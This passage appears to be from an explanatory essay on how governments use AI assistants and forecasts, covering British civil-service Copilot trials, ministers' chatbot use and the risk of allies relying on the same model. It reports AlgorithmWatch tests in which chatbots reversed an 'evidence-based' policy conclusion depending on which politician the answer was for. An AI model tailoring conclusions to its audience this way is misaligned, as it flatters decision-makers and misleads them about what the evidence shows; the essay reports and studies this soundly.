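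Leaders who ignore warnings may be responding to incentives that favour waiting. Suppose precautions against a threat cost $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage if the threat is real. They are worth taking whenever the threat's probability is above 2%. A minister who acts on ten separate warnings, each with a 10% chance of being right, spends $10 billion and prevents $50 billion of damage on average. But voters will see about nine expensive false alarms. More accurate forecasts would reduce the number of false alarms, but they would not give ministers credit for the disasters they prevent.

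Acting early is riskier in a nuclear crisis, where the precaution might be putting bombers on alert. A rival could see that as preparation for an attack. So a government might have good reason to believe a warning and still take no visible action.

### Civil servants with AI assistants

Officials have taken up general AI assistants much faster than they took up forecasting. In the last three months of 2024, the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. The Government Digital Service reported in 2025 that users estimated they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, and that 82% did not want to go back to working without it.

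The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its 1,000 licences separately, with less positive results. Its staff were mostly satisfied, and they wrote reports and emails faster with the assistant, but they analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no evidence that the time saved had made it more productive. The Colorado examiners had similarly liked a tool that barely helped them. Both British evaluations, which covered office work, are good evidence that civil servants will use AI if it appears in software they already have open, but they do not show whether ministers make better decisions as a result.

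Leaders' use of AI is harder to study. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the effects of algorithms, reports that the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper he often uses chatbots for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry said he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. In Britain, New Scientist obtained a technology secretary's ChatGPT questions, which included a request for podcasts to appear on, but the government then rejected broader requests as "vexatious". Researchers can't learn how leaders use AI advice if governments treat that use as private.

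The same group tested chatbots on questions an official might ask. In one case it asked which policy the evidence most strongly supported, and changed only the politician the answer was for. Switching from a Social Democrat to a Christian Democrat reversed the conclusion, although the prompt repeatedly asked for an answer based on evidence. This did not happen every time, and AlgorithmWatch describes the tests as small and preliminary. Some official guidance encourages staff to tell the chatbot whom a briefing is for. If the same reversal happened in a crisis, a president known to favour force and one known to favour talks could receive opposite readings of the same intelligence, each presented as what the evidence shows.

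Governments have paid for forecasts as well. The United States ran an internal prediction market for its intelligence analysts for about a decade and closed it in 2020, and Britain started a similar platform, Cosmic Bazaar, that year. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the AI forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government, though hedge funds are usually the industry's quickest buyers. A fund can make money within days by acting on a good forecast, whereas an intelligence agency that acts on one may find that the minister disagrees.

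### When many governments consult the same model

Governments that adopt these tools mostly buy them from the same few companies. Britain's civil service built its own assistant, Redbox, on models from American suppliers, and more than 6,000 officials were using it in the summer of 2025. By October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft's product had become freely available to many departments. The Cabinet Office turned to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice arranged for 2,500 staff to have ChatGPT. AlgorithmWatch warns that if officials ask similar chatbots similar questions, the matching answers can look like a consensus.

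Leaders can become far too confident if they treat assessments from the same AI model as independent. Suppose three allied governments each assess whether a rival is about to attack. Each assessment is right 90% of the time, and an attack seemed as likely as not beforehand. If the governments work independently and all predict an attack, the odds that they are right are 729 to 1 (9 × 9 × 9). If all three repeat one model's answer, the odds are 9 to 1. A president who hears the same conclusion from all three governments has no easy way to tell whether they reached it independently.

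Buying from several suppliers may not solve the problem. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, run a public website where AI agents debate on behalf of their users. They scored the similarity of the agents' opinions on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Opinions that agents wrote from their general notes about a user scored 0.745 on average. Agents that users had connected from outside, which presumably ran on a wider range of models, scored 0.747. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Opinions written after the agent interviewed its user about the topic were more varied, at 0.649, but there were only 33 of them.

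That result suggests two simple precautions. Officials could write down their own assessment before consulting any model, and agencies could record which systems contributed to a report, so that readers could tell whether matching judgements were reached independently or came from the same system. For the same reason, intelligence services already track whether several reports come from a single human source.

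The bargaining model of war suggests that a shared forecast might help rivals settle a dispute, but rivals are much less likely than allies to use the same AI system. Germany's guidelines on government AI already aim to avoid dependence on American companies, and China and Russia have far stronger reasons to avoid it. Probably, then, allies will make the same mistakes at the same time, while rivals, who most need a common view of a crisis, will use different systems.
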